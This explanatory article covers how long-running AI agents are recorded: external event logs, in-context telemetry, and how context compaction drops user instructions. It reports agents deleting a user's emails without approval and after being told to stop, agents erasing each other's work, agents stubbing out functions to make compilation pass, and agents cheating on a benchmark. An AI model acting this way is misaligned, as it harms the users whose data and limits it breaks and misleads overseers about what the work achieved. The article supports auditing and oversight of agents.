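# Recording what long-running AI agents do: event logs outside the model and reports inside its context

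## What a long agent run produces and who needs to read it

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result, until it declares the task done or someone stops it. Programmers use agents for jobs such as fixing bugs and translating code between programming languages, and some of these jobs now take hours. A run is one continuous piece of agent work, from when the task is set to when it ends, including any restarts. The run's transcript is the long, complete sequence of messages, commands and results it produces.

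A language model can take in only so much text at a time, and the transcript of a long run exceeds that limit. The program around the model shortens or drops older material so that the work can continue. But the people responsible for the run may later want exactly the material that is no longer in the model's input. Engineers therefore record agent activity both outside the model's input and inside it.

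### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only turns text into text. An ordinary program, the harness, does everything else. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent systems from 2026, describes the harness as the coordinating layer that decides which observations reach the model, how actions run and how state persists. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through one such harness in detail, that of OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI. One pass through its loop, or step, goes like this:

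1. The harness assembles the context, which is the text that the model will receive for this one call. In Codex it opens with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the limits on what the agent may do and the current folder. The user's request comes next, followed by everything that has happened since.
2. The model answers, either with a final message or with a tool call. A tool call is a structured request such as "run this shell command in this folder".
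3. The harness executes the tool call. The model never touches the machine directly.
4. The harness appends the call and its output to the context and queries the model again.

The loop ends when the model answers without a tool call. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that act in the physical world, uses the same convention and fits the whole control flow into a few lines of code. However, the paper uses "turn" for a single step, while Bolin uses it for everything between the user's message and the agent's final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls.

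Models process text as tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, including the input and the model's answer.

Suppose a coding agent spends three hours migrating a company's database to a new system. It takes one step every 30 seconds, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of commands, results and the model's own text. The context window holds 200,000 tokens. At minute 5, the user tells the agent never to touch the `invoices` table. By the end, the agent has taken 360 steps and the transcript has reached 720,000 tokens, or 3.6 times the window. The user's instruction is about 20,000 tokens from the start.

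Each call resends everything that came before it, so the total amount of text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. After 50 steps of the migration, the harness has sent about 2.5 million tokens, of which only 100,000 were new (illustrative figures). Prompt caching makes this affordable. When a new input begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider reuses the computation for that text and charges less for it. Bolin explains that the match has to be exact, so the Codex team tries hard not to alter anything already in the context. If the user switches folders or changes the agent's permissions partway through, Codex appends a new message instead of editing the old one, so the context works much like a log as long as it fits in the model's context window.

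When the transcript no longer fits in the context window, the harness can compact or truncate it. Compaction replaces older parts of the context with a shorter summary. Truncation cuts text, for instance by dropping the oldest messages or keeping only the first and last lines of a long test output. Both lose information. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks the size of the context after every tool result and, if it is over a threshold, compacts before the next model call. Codex does something similar. Its early version asked the model to write a plain-text summary, but the current one calls an OpenAI service that returns a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. The encrypted item carries the model's understanding of the conversation forward, but people can't read it. After the first compaction, the context no longer matches the transcript.

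### How long real runs last

Most agent work is short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from when it started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. These are interactive sessions, and the clock restarts whenever the agent stops to ask something, so a whole run can last longer than any of its timed stretches. Even so, a three-hour run is at the long end of ordinary use.

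*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports how agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into the language Rust over 11 days in May 2026. Sumner set up about 50 automated workflows, in which one agent wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in it and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents were working at once. The agents had separate contexts, so the project was many runs rather than one. If some workflow was always active, the average workflow lasted at least about five hours, but Sumner does not give the length of any single agent's run. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, and the figures are his own.

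Token counts give a better sense of the run's size than the number of days. Before the team merged the new code, the models had produced 690 million tokens of output, enough to fill a 200,000-token context window about 3,450 times. They had also read 5.9 billion tokens of fresh input and 72 billion from cache, so the provider had already processed more than nine-tenths of what they read.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes "time horizons" for leading models, which readers often mistake for the length of agent runs. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR (2026) cites a horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. These figures are human working times, not the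 model's running times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR does not report exact running times, because these depend heavily on the provider and the set-up.

So a time horizon is a poor guide to how much recording a run needs, which depends on the number of tokens. Elapsed time is not much better, because an agent that spends two of its three hours waiting for a build to finish may never fill its context window, while a fast one that reads large files can fill it in minutes.

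### Three readers

The first user of a run's record is the agent itself, which has to continue the work. An observer, who may be a person or a monitoring program, watches the run in progress and has to decide whether to step in. A reviewer, also a person or a program, examines the run afterwards and has to establish what happened. The same engineer can be the observer during a run and the reviewer afterwards.

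Suppose the database migration has reached minute 150. To decide what to do next, the agent needs the current state of the migration, the next table in line and the rule about `invoices`. It does not need 400 lines of test output from minute 12, which would do some harm by taking space from information that matters. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats the selection of context as an essential part of any agent because the model performs worse when useful information is buried in accumulated history.

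An observer needs to know whether to stop the agent now. A few current facts are usually enough to decide, such as whether the agent is making progress, repeating itself or going near anything off limits. When Anthropic had its model classify why people interrupted Claude Code, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive. People who no longer approve every action need another way to notice trouble, and Anthropic found that users rely more on observation as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

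The Bun project shows how little time there can be to react. About two minutes into the main translation, the agents began issuing version-control commands that set aside or erased one another's unsaved work in a shared folder. Sumner had the workflow changed to forbid those commands. Later he noticed that some agents had taken "get all the crates to compile" (a crate is a unit of Rust code) as permission to replace faulty functions with empty stand-ins. One sign was long comments justifying workarounds. The observer had to read what the agents were writing to catch this, because a falling count of compiler errors would have looked like success.

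The reviewer of the migration needs to know whether the agent changed `invoices` and what was in its context when it did. This requires the exact command, its time and result, and the context the model received on that call. If the instruction from minute 5 was still in the context, the agent disobeyed it. If compaction had removed the instruction, the harness is at least partly at fault. The two cases need different repairs, but the reviewer cannot tell them apart from the damaged table alone.

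A reviewer cannot know in advance which details will matter, so completeness matters more than brevity. Suppose the agent writes "41 of 60 tables migrated, no problems". That note is good enough for the agent to continue from, and it may satisfy an observer, but a reviewer has to check it. Sumner did a small check like this before he merged the Rust code. All the tests had passed, and he confirmed by hand that they had run and not been skipped.

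### Event log, in-context telemetry and memory

An event log is a sequence of structured records that the harness or another program writes and stores outside the context. It is append-only, meaning that the program adds new records without changing or deleting earlier ones. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes such a log in Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs agents for its customers. The service logs every model call, tool call and result, and a developer can reconstruct a whole run from the log at any point. The log takes up no room in the context window, but the agent can't see any of it unless the harness passes some back.

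In-context telemetry is information about the run that the model reads in its context on its next call. The part the agent writes is its self-report. In Codex, for example, the model can use a tool to update a written plan and add an explanation. The harness inserts the rest, such as the messages Codex appends when the folder or the permissions change. A line stating how many tokens remain would be another example. The agent can act on this information immediately, but it takes up part of the context window, and compaction can shorten or remove it.

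The difference matters to researchers as well as engineers. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines agent logs as execution records that instrumentation (code added to a program to record what it does) produces while the agent runs. The survey covers 90 core studies and excludes work in which the sequence of an agent's actions served only as working context.

Agent memory consists of notes, files or database entries that an agent can consult later in the same run or in another one. It is easy to confuse with event logs and self-reports because it is usually stored outside the context, like a log, and often written by the agent, like a self-report, but it has a different purpose. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes memory as a way to carry an agent's state across time, so that the model can look up what it would otherwise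 have to work out again. Two examples from the Bun project are a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust and a table of how long each piece of data should stay in use. Both were meant to help later agents write better code, and a reviewer could not use either to find out which agent had deleted a file on the second day.

Useful memory is selective, and an agent should correct it when it turns out to be wrong, but these properties make it poor evidence of what the agent did. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* therefore keeps memory separate from the audit log. Agents can change the memory files, and the log tracks every change, including which agent and session a memory came from.

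The boundary is not strict, because a log can also help the agent. In Managed Agents, the model can query the stored events of its own session and bring earlier material back into its context. Anthropic presents this as a remedy for compaction, since a compacted message is recoverable only if something has stored it. The event log then serves partly as memory, but it remains a log as long as the agent can read the old records and cannot rewrite them.

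## Why the context window cannot be the full record

While a run still fits in the context window, its context is also a complete copy of the transcript. The case for keeping a separate record of a long run rests on four premises:

1. The run produces more tokens than the context window holds.
2. The harness therefore drops or rewrites some of the text before the run ends.
3. At that moment, nobody knows what a reviewer will later ask.
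4. People and programs outside the run can read the context only if something copies it out.

If these premises are all true, a full record needs storage outside the context. Many runs never fill the window, so the first premise doesn't hold for them. But outsiders need a copy of the context for every run, however short, so someone has to make one. In a long run, the copying has to go on throughout, because a copy made at the end would lack whatever the harness had already removed.

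### How fast the window fills

Three quantities determine how long a run takes to fill its window:

fill time = (window size ÷ tokens per step) × seconds per step

In the database migration, 200,000 tokens at 2,000 per step makes 100 steps, and at 30 seconds each the window is full after 50 minutes. A window of a million tokens would last 4 hours 10 minutes, so the entire three-hour run would fit. The agent's habits matter as much as the size of the window, as these illustrative figures show:

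| Window (tokens) | Tokens per step | Seconds per step | Fill time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 30 | 50 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 30 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 200,000 | 10,000 (reads large files) | 15 | 5 minutes |
| 200,000 | 500 (waits for builds) | 60 | 6 hours 40 minutes |

So "an hour" is only a rule of thumb for when a run outgrows its context. It is about right for a 200,000-token window and steps like the migration's, but badly wrong for the cases in the last two rows.

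In practice, the space runs out sooner than the formula predicts. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most harnesses compact at 90–95% of the window. The standing instructions also take up room before any work begins. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) puts Claude Code's opening prompt at about 20,000 tokens. If the migration's harness compacted at 90% and started with a prompt of that size, the agent would have 160,000 tokens left for the work and would use them up in 40 minutes (illustrative figures).

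Some real sessions are far larger than either window. In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined twelve sessions totalling 112 MB. The median was about 11 MB, which they convert to roughly 6 million tokens, or 30 windows of 200,000 tokens. They chose the sessions for their size, so the median does not represent typical sessions. Their token count also comes from the raw log files, which contain many escape characters and bookkeeping data that the model never had to read. But even if such overhead made up nine-tenths of the median file, the remaining 600,000 tokens would fill a 200,000-token window three times.

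### The instruction from minute 5

At minute 50, the migration's harness prompts the model for a summary and discards everything else. The summary takes 10,000 tokens (all figures in this example are illustrative). It lists the finished tables, the remaining tables and some decisions about column types, but omits the rule about `invoices`. The window fills again at about minutes 97 and 145. Each time, the model writes the new summary from a context that starts with the old one, so the rule stays lost unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it written down somewhere. Soon after minute 145, the agent reaches `invoices` on its list and migrates it.

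A reviewer who has only the final context sees an agent that worked through its list. The user insists that they had put `invoices` off limits. The reviewer cannot check this, because the context no longer contains the instruction or the first summary that omitted it.

Something very similar seems to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, who was using the open-source assistant OpenClaw. She told it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing without her approval. By her account, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction was lost. The agent began deleting emails and continued after she told it to stop. The diagnosis is Yue's own, and one incident cannot show how often this happens.

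Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the incident into an experiment. They gave an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

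The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that had lost the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 that had kept it (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. So compaction usually explains an unauthorised deletion, but a reviewer cannot assume that it does, because the agent sometimes deleted emails while the instruction was still in its context.

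### How often compaction loses instructions

The same researchers built a larger test, ConPACT, around "side constraints", which are instructions about how to do a task that leave its goal unchanged. They inserted 15 such constraints into 150 long histories of chat, tool use and web research, most of them about 100,000 tokens long, and compacted each history once. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the constraints. No method kept more than 28.6% of another 126 constraints that occurred naturally in real coding tasks.

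On the tool-use histories, retention reached about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long and fell as it grew. In the chat and research histories, most of the summarising models were more likely to keep a constraint placed near the end than one placed at the start, so an instruction given at minute 5 may be at greater risk of being lost. Marking a constraint as important helped somewhat, but on the tool-use histories retention stayed below 40% even with the best wording.

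That test used mostly small, open models, and the researchers had stitched many of the histories together from separate sessions on similar topics. Salle and colleagues used stronger models on real long runs. In one of their benchmarks, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from a working copy that it can run but not read. The task prompt sets three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write something original. Although the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

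The models behind these averages differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules per compaction, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. The GPT models, which omitted the most, also compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold, so they probably supply most of the late summaries. Some of the apparent rise in omissions over a run may therefore come from a change in which models are being averaged. Still, the mechanism that Salle and colleagues propose is hard to dispute: a model that summarises a summary can't restore a rule that the earlier summary left out.

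They also looked at 44 real sessions between people and Claude Code, in which the next summary kept 81% of the 269 constraints that users had given. This conflicts less with the 17% figure than it seems to, because more than a third of these constraints described features that users wanted built, and summaries lost only 6.2% of those. They lost 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. On these figures, an instruction of the last kind, such as "Never touch the `invoices` table", has slightly less than a two-in-three chance of surviving one compaction. As an illustration, if each later compaction were equally risky, the instruction would have about a one-in-four chance of surviving the migration's three.

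### Compaction as a prediction

The model that writes the summary has to predict what information later steps will need. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and presents a system that checks the prediction. Normally the agent stops while the model writes the summary. Slipstream lets the agent continue for a few steps with its original context, and a judge model then compares the summary with what the agent did in those steps. If the agent relied on a fact that the summary lacks, the system repairs the summary before replacing the original context with it.

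In tests of two open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, and BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, missing information caused roughly 90% of the compaction failures. The rest involved invented or altered information. In one case, the agent was supposed to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code.

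The errors that showed up did so quickly. On BrowseComp, 97% first appeared in the agent's next step and all of them within two steps. On SWE-bench Verified, 60% appeared in the next step and 88% within three. Checking the summaries raised the success rate in every configuration, by up to 8.8 percentage points. In a separate comparison on SWE-bench Verified, running the compaction in the background without the check barely changed accuracy, so the improvement there came from the check. However, this system compacted coding runs at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and searches at 16,000 to 64,000, well below where most harnesses do.

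The check works because the agent's next few steps show what the agent needs, but they show very little of what a reviewer will need. In the migration, the agent spends the minutes after the first compaction on other tables, so a judge comparing the summary with those steps would have no reason to object that the `invoices` rule was missing. The reviewer's question arises hours later, when someone notices the damage, and it might be about something that looked even less important at minute 50, such as a warning in the output of a backup command.

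### Reading the context from outside

The harness holds the context for each call in memory, sends it to the provider and builds the next one. Unless something writes the context to disk, it is lost when the process ends, so a crash at minute 49 would erase the record of the migration's first 98 steps. A person watching the terminal sees only what the harness prints. They could ask the agent what happened, but its answer would be an account of the context rather than a copy of it.

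### Larger windows

One objection is that context windows keep growing. Two of the models in Salle and colleagues' main comparisons have windows of about a million tokens. That is enough to hold the whole migration, so the instruction from minute 5 would still be there at the end.

However, a model may not use text well even when it fits in the window. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on 15 office and data tasks, such as collecting exam dates from emails and a course website. It kept the instructions the same while increasing the material from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with 75 versions of the tasks at each of seven sizes. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96.0% at the smallest size to 14.7% at the largest. Its window is 200,000 tokens, so the harness had to cut older text at the largest size. Gemini 3 Flash has a window of about a million tokens, so its text did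 not have to be cut to fit, but its success rate still fell from 64.0% to 17.3%.

The agents ignored format instructions. One read only the first 100 products in a shop with more than 200 and concluded that none of them matched. Another correctly found a machine reading of 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46. Part of the decline must come from the tasks themselves, since an agent that processes more emails has more chances to make a mistake. The models also date from late 2025, and newer ones may cope better.

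Long contexts also cost money. Semenov and Dorofeev found that letting the context grow beyond 120,000 tokens sharply raised their costs without improving accuracy, and Chen and colleagues cite advice from Anthropic to compact some workloads at only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. A harness may therefore discard text long before the window is full. When it does, the fill-time formula should use the compaction threshold, which cannot exceed the window size.

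Larger context windows make the log simpler to produce, but they don't make it unnecessary. If windows were unlimited and models used all of the text perfectly, the final context would contain the whole transcript, and nobody would need to save text before a compaction. Someone would still have to save that context for a reviewer, and a run that crashed before the end would leave nothing to review unless the harness had been saving the context throughout.

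### Better compaction and selective eviction

A more interesting objection is that, although some information must be dropped, a good harness can choose what to keep. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, list any constraints and attach the list to each summary. The lists contained over 90% of the constraints. In multiple-choice tests, the model that received them chose the compliant answer 93–96% of the time, compared with about 54% when it received only the summary.

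Semenov and Dorofeev avoid summaries written under pressure altogether. Their method, Context Window Lifecycle, is a form of structured context eviction, in which the harness deletes whole pieces of the history according to fixed rules. It works like this:

1. The agent marks its work as a series of episodes, using a special tool. An exploratory episode gathers information, for instance by reading files. An action episode changes something.
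2. When it opens an action episode, the agent names the exploratory episodes that the action depends on. When it closes an exploratory episode, it writes a short description of what it learned.
3. If the context exceeds a set budget, the harness picks the oldest finished action episode. It turns to exploratory episodes only when no action episode is left to evict, and it never evicts one while an action that depends on it is still in the context.
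4. Within the chosen episode, the harness deletes the most expendable text first, such as long search results, then smaller tool outputs, and finally the whole episode. It stops as soon as the context fits the budget.

The harness never deletes the user's messages, so the `invoices` rule would survive.

In a test of this, GPT-5.4 did entire benchmarks in one continuous session with a budget of 80,000 tokens, and the results were compared with those from a fresh session for each task. On Terminal Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, the continuous session scored 68.25% and the fresh sessions 68.40%. On three other benchmarks, the difference was at most 3 percentage points in either direction. The long session processed over 80 million tokens, though this total very probably counts the same text every time the harness sent it.

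These results are good but limited. The researchers tested their own system, three to five times per benchmark, and the tasks were independent, so forgetting earlier tasks would not have hurt an agent's performance on later ones. They also ran three short series of related tasks on real software projects. In the hardest series, on the Linux kernel, their agent could reuse details from an earlier task, while an agent with ordinary compaction had to look them up again. But each agent attempted this series only once, and both had trouble with the last task.

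Deleting text from the context can lose constraints, just as rewriting it can. In ConPACT, the crudest form of deletion, which kept only the last five turns, lost practically every inserted constraint. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) leans towards the view that deletion is safe and rewriting causes the trouble, because an earlier experiment found that replacing old tool outputs with placeholders worked as well as summarising. But that experiment measured how many tasks the agent solved, and Salle and colleagues point out that it always left the original task prompt in the context, so the rules in that prompt were never at risk.

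After compaction, whether a model respects the user's limits depends on whether those limits are still in the context. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested this with three versions of the same context: the original, a compacted version that kept the user's limits, and a compacted version without them. The models never overstepped the limits with the first two versions, but did in 87% of cases with the third. The experiment used situations already known to produce many failures, so 87% is not the rate to expect in everyday use.

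So careful eviction can protect the instruction from minute 5, but it does much less for the reviewer. Semenov and Dorofeev evict actions first because the agent can look up their results in the files or the database. That is sensible for an agent, but the reviewer needs the command that changed `invoices`, with its time and result, and the damaged table contains none of these. An eviction rule can therefore delete text that the agent no longer needs but the reviewer does. No rule can avoid this problem entirely, because a 720,000-token transcript does not fit in 200,000 tokens and a reviewer might want any part of it.

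### Copies held by the provider

The provider of a hosted model receives the complete context of every call. If it stored every context, a reviewer could compare those from just before and just after minute 50 and see that the `invoices` rule had disappeared. So the full record may already exist, and some providers offer one as a service, such as Anthropic's session log in Managed Agents.

This is a good reason not to build a second log, but the argument still holds because the provider's storage is also outside the context. The provider, rather than the team, now holds the log, so the team has to find out how long the provider keeps it and whether they can access it. Stored requests are also an awkward form of log because each call resends earlier text. The migration's 360 calls would add up to about 36 million tokens, 50 times the length of the transcript (illustrative figures).

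The model provider's records also have gaps, because the provider receives the result of a tool call only when the harness sends it back. If the agent requests the deletion of a table and the harness crashes just after running the command, the provider has a record of the request but no evidence of whether the table was deleted.

### Files and version history

A coding agent leaves its work on disk, and version control, which stores successive states of files, shows how the work changed. This is often enough to get the job done. Salle and colleagues call current benchmarks compaction-friendly because the goal is fixed and the agent can reread its own files after a compaction. Compaction did more harm to the rules because they existed only in the context.

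A reviewer has less information, because version control stores only the states that somebody chose to save. It doesn't store what the agent read, which attempts failed between saves, what the user said at minute 5, or changes to a live database. The agent can often alter it, too. In the Bun project, agents used version-control commands to erase one another's unsaved work.

Writing more to disk can fill these gaps. In one of Salle and colleagues' set-ups, the harness saved the complete message history to a file before each compaction, and the new summary included the file's location. Such a file is an external log. Files the agent writes itself are also outside the context, but they contain only what the agent chose to record.

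### Finishing the task and reviewing the run

Agents mostly don't seem to need an external log to finish their work. In the experiment just described, the saved history did not improve scores on any of the three benchmarks. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, two of the models scored about the same with the history, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. For the two models with million-token windows, compacting at 380,000 tokens instead of 160,000 also made no measurable difference.

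Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, measured the harm done by individual compactions, in which a summary replaces the agent's context. They studied 197 compactions from runs on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. For each one, they restored the apps to their state at the time of compaction and had the agent finish the task nine times with the original context and nine times with the summary. Agents usually manage to look up again what they have lost. The summary made the rest of the run longer in 151 of the 197 cases, but by more than five steps in only 12. It lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points in 11 cases.

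That recovery is not fully reliable. When Min and colleagues gave agents smaller windows, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts fell much faster than the share solved at least once, so compaction made the agents less dependable before it made tasks impossible. This may matter a good deal to a team that runs an agent once and needs the result, but better summaries or a larger window would be a more natural remedy than a log the agent never reads.

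An agent that no longer has a table's column names in its context can query the database again, but a reviewer cannot recover what the context held at minute 50 once it is gone. Successful runs may need review too. Of the 130 compactions that Min and colleagues examined in successful runs, 27 had lowered the agent's chances of success, which the final results did not show.

Missing text matters most when assigning blame, because blame depends on the order of events. On ProgramBench, some agents cheated, and many summaries had lost the rules against cheating. Salle and colleagues found that the cheating had begun before the first compaction, so compaction could not have started it. They could establish this only because they had the text from before that compaction.

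## What reporting from inside the loop gives and costs

In-context telemetry can help an agent correct itself during a run, but it uses up context, and much of the telemetry depends on the agent describing its own work correctly.

### Readings, notes and logged entries

In-context telemetry takes three forms. Readings are measurements that the harness inserts, such as elapsed time, remaining tokens or money, or the number of failed commands. Notes are the agent's own descriptions of its work, including plans, progress updates and the final report. Logged entries are notes that the agent submits through a tool call, so the harness stores a copy outside the context.

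These invented examples are from minute 40 of the database migration. A reading might be "40 minutes elapsed, 40,000 tokens left, 3 failed commands". A note might be "Customer tables finished, starting on orders". For a logged entry, the agent might call a tool named `record_decision` with the text "Storing prices as whole cents because the new system rounds decimals".

| Form | Who writes it | Who can read it | What compaction does to it |
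|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The harness | The agent, and anyone else to whom the harness shows it | Old readings vanish or go stale, but the harness can insert a new one |
| Note | The agent | The agent, and the user if the harness displays it | Only what the summary repeats survives, unless something has saved the note |
| Logged entry | The agent writes the text, and the harness can add the time | Anyone with access to the log, and the agent while the call is in its context | The stored copy survives, but the copy in the context may not |

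A stored entry is good evidence that the agent wrote those words at that time, but it is still a self-report. An entry that reads "all 60 tables verified" doesn't prove that the agent verified them. If the harness already logs every model call, it also stores the agent's notes, so the main advantage of a logged entry is a fixed format that a program can search.

### What only the agent can report

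A record of tool calls shows that an agent created a file, but often not why. *Experiments on agent decision observability* describes a prototype that the developer hazbeen built to fill this gap. About every six events, the harness asks the model to look back and say whether it made a decision. If it did, the harness groups the relevant records under that decision. Each question requires an extra model call, so if one event were one step, the migration would need 60 extra calls (an illustrative figure). hazbeen has not tried the method on sessions of 1,000 records or more. The reason the model states may also differ from the one that led to the decision.

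Agents have a lot to report when asked. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents 4,799 questions about their own work on 37 coding tasks, and the agents scored 93.6%. The researchers questioned a copy of the agent restored from a checkpoint, so the questions took up no space in the original run's context.

The agent can also say what it is deliberately leaving alone. Suppose the migration's harness had asked the agent to list the limits it was working under at minute 55, just after the first compaction. The `invoices` rule would have been missing from the answer, and the user could have repeated it an hour and a half before the agent reached that table. An event log would contain the same evidence, but someone would have to compare the compaction summary with the original instruction to find it.

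Another advantage is that notes adapt to the task. The harness can count only what its programmer thought to count, but an agent can report that two tables depend on each other and have to move together. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a web-search agent keep a tree-shaped plan that marked steps as finished, failed or partly finished. Failed steps stayed in the plan so that the agent wouldn't repeat them. When the agent proposed an answer, it checked each condition in the question, then decided whether to accept the answer, continue searching or try another approach. To correct itself this way, an agent needs a record it can read during the run.

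### The cost in tokens

Suppose the migration's harness inserts a 100-token reading at every step (all figures for the migration here and under caching are illustrative). After 100 steps, the readings take up 10,000 tokens, or 5% of the window. They also bring compaction forward by about two and a half minutes, because steps of 2,100 tokens fill the window after 95 steps instead of 100.

If every reading stays in the context, the harness resends it on every later call. The first call contains one reading, the second contains two, and the hundredth contains a hundred. Leaving aside the slightly earlier compaction, the extra input is

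100 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 100 × (100 × 101 ÷ 2) = 505,000 tokens.

The work itself uses 10.1 million input tokens over the same 100 calls, so the readings add only 5% to the input, the same share they add to each step. A 1,000-token status report at every step would add 50%, which is much harder to justify.

The harness could instead keep only the latest reading. The extra input over 100 calls would fall to 10,000 tokens, and the readings would never take up more than 100 tokens of the context window.

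Notes have a further cost because the model has to generate them. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) lists January 2026 prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Writing a note therefore costs five times as much as sending a reading of the same length, and the harness resends both afterwards.

### What caching saves

In the same price list, cached input for Sonnet 4.5 cost $0.30 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal rate, while writing new text to the cache cost $3.75 per million. The migration's 505,000 tokens of readings would cost $1.52 without caching and about $0.19 with it. But cached text takes up as much of the context window as uncached text, so caching does not postpone compaction.

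The cache requires an exact match, so the discount also depends on where the harness puts the reading. If the harness puts the time or the remaining tokens at the top of the context, the match fails on every call and the provider has to process everything again. Over 100 steps, the migration's input would then cost about $30 instead of $3.70.

Lumer and colleagues measured something very close to this. In their no-cache condition, a new identifier at the start of each prompt made every cache match fail, which they compare to putting a timestamp or user details there. They ran web-research agents with 10,000 tokens of standing instructions, in 40 sessions for each model and condition. Caching cut costs by 78–81% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by 28–48% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on which parts of the prompt the provider could cache. Most of the saving came from the standing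 instructions, so these percentages are at best a rough guide for a run whose history is far longer than its instructions.

The best place for a reading is at the end of the context, where the harness can replace it at each step with little loss. The provider then has to reprocess only the text after the old reading, most of which is new anyway. Deleting old readings from further back loses more of the cache, because everything after the first deletion must be reprocessed. Lumer and colleagues warn that pruning or summarising old tool calls has the same effect. A harness can wait to clear old readings until compaction, which rewrites the context anyway. It should save them to the event log first, because a reviewer may need to know what the agent had read before it made a decision.

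The cache still expires even when a reading is well placed. Providers kept cached text for 5 minutes to 24 hours, so after a ten-minute build an agent might pay full price for its next call.

### Readings that change the run

Because an agent can act on what it reads, telemetry can change the behaviour it reports. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a possible case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it sensed its context limit approaching, a habit sometimes called "context anxiety". Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the harness to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 did not show the habit in the same harness, so the resets served no purpose.

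Anthropic does not say that a displayed token count caused this, and a model might respond to the length of its context alone. So the case shows that a model can react badly to an approaching limit and that its successor may not, but it is only weak evidence against displaying the count. The wording of the count may matter too. At minute 45 of the migration, "20,000 tokens until the next summary" would be more accurate than "20,000 tokens left", which could suggest that the work has to end soon even though the agent can continue after compaction.

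In Liu and colleagues' experiments, agents could search the web and open pages, up to 100 times each. Without a budget display, they often stopped early because they concluded that their answer was good enough or that they were stuck. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they made only about 14 searches per question on average.

The researchers then had the harness add a count of the calls used and remaining after every tool result. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but all three models improved on all three sets of search questions. On BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8% with the count and a budget of 10 calls per tool, about the same as the 12.6% it scored without the count and a budget of 100. The cost per question fell from 9.9 to 6.8 cents.

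However, the display contained advice as well as numbers. It opened with guidance on how to use tools at different budget levels, and each later block included an instruction to make the best use of the agent's resources. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the advice.

An agent with an accurate count of the resources it has used may still misjudge how much more it needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models on puzzles, search questions, software bugs and a simulated warehouse. They replayed each run to the model up to a given step, added a summary of the resources used so far, and asked how much more the task would take or whether it had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the model underestimated the resources still needed more often than it overestimated them.

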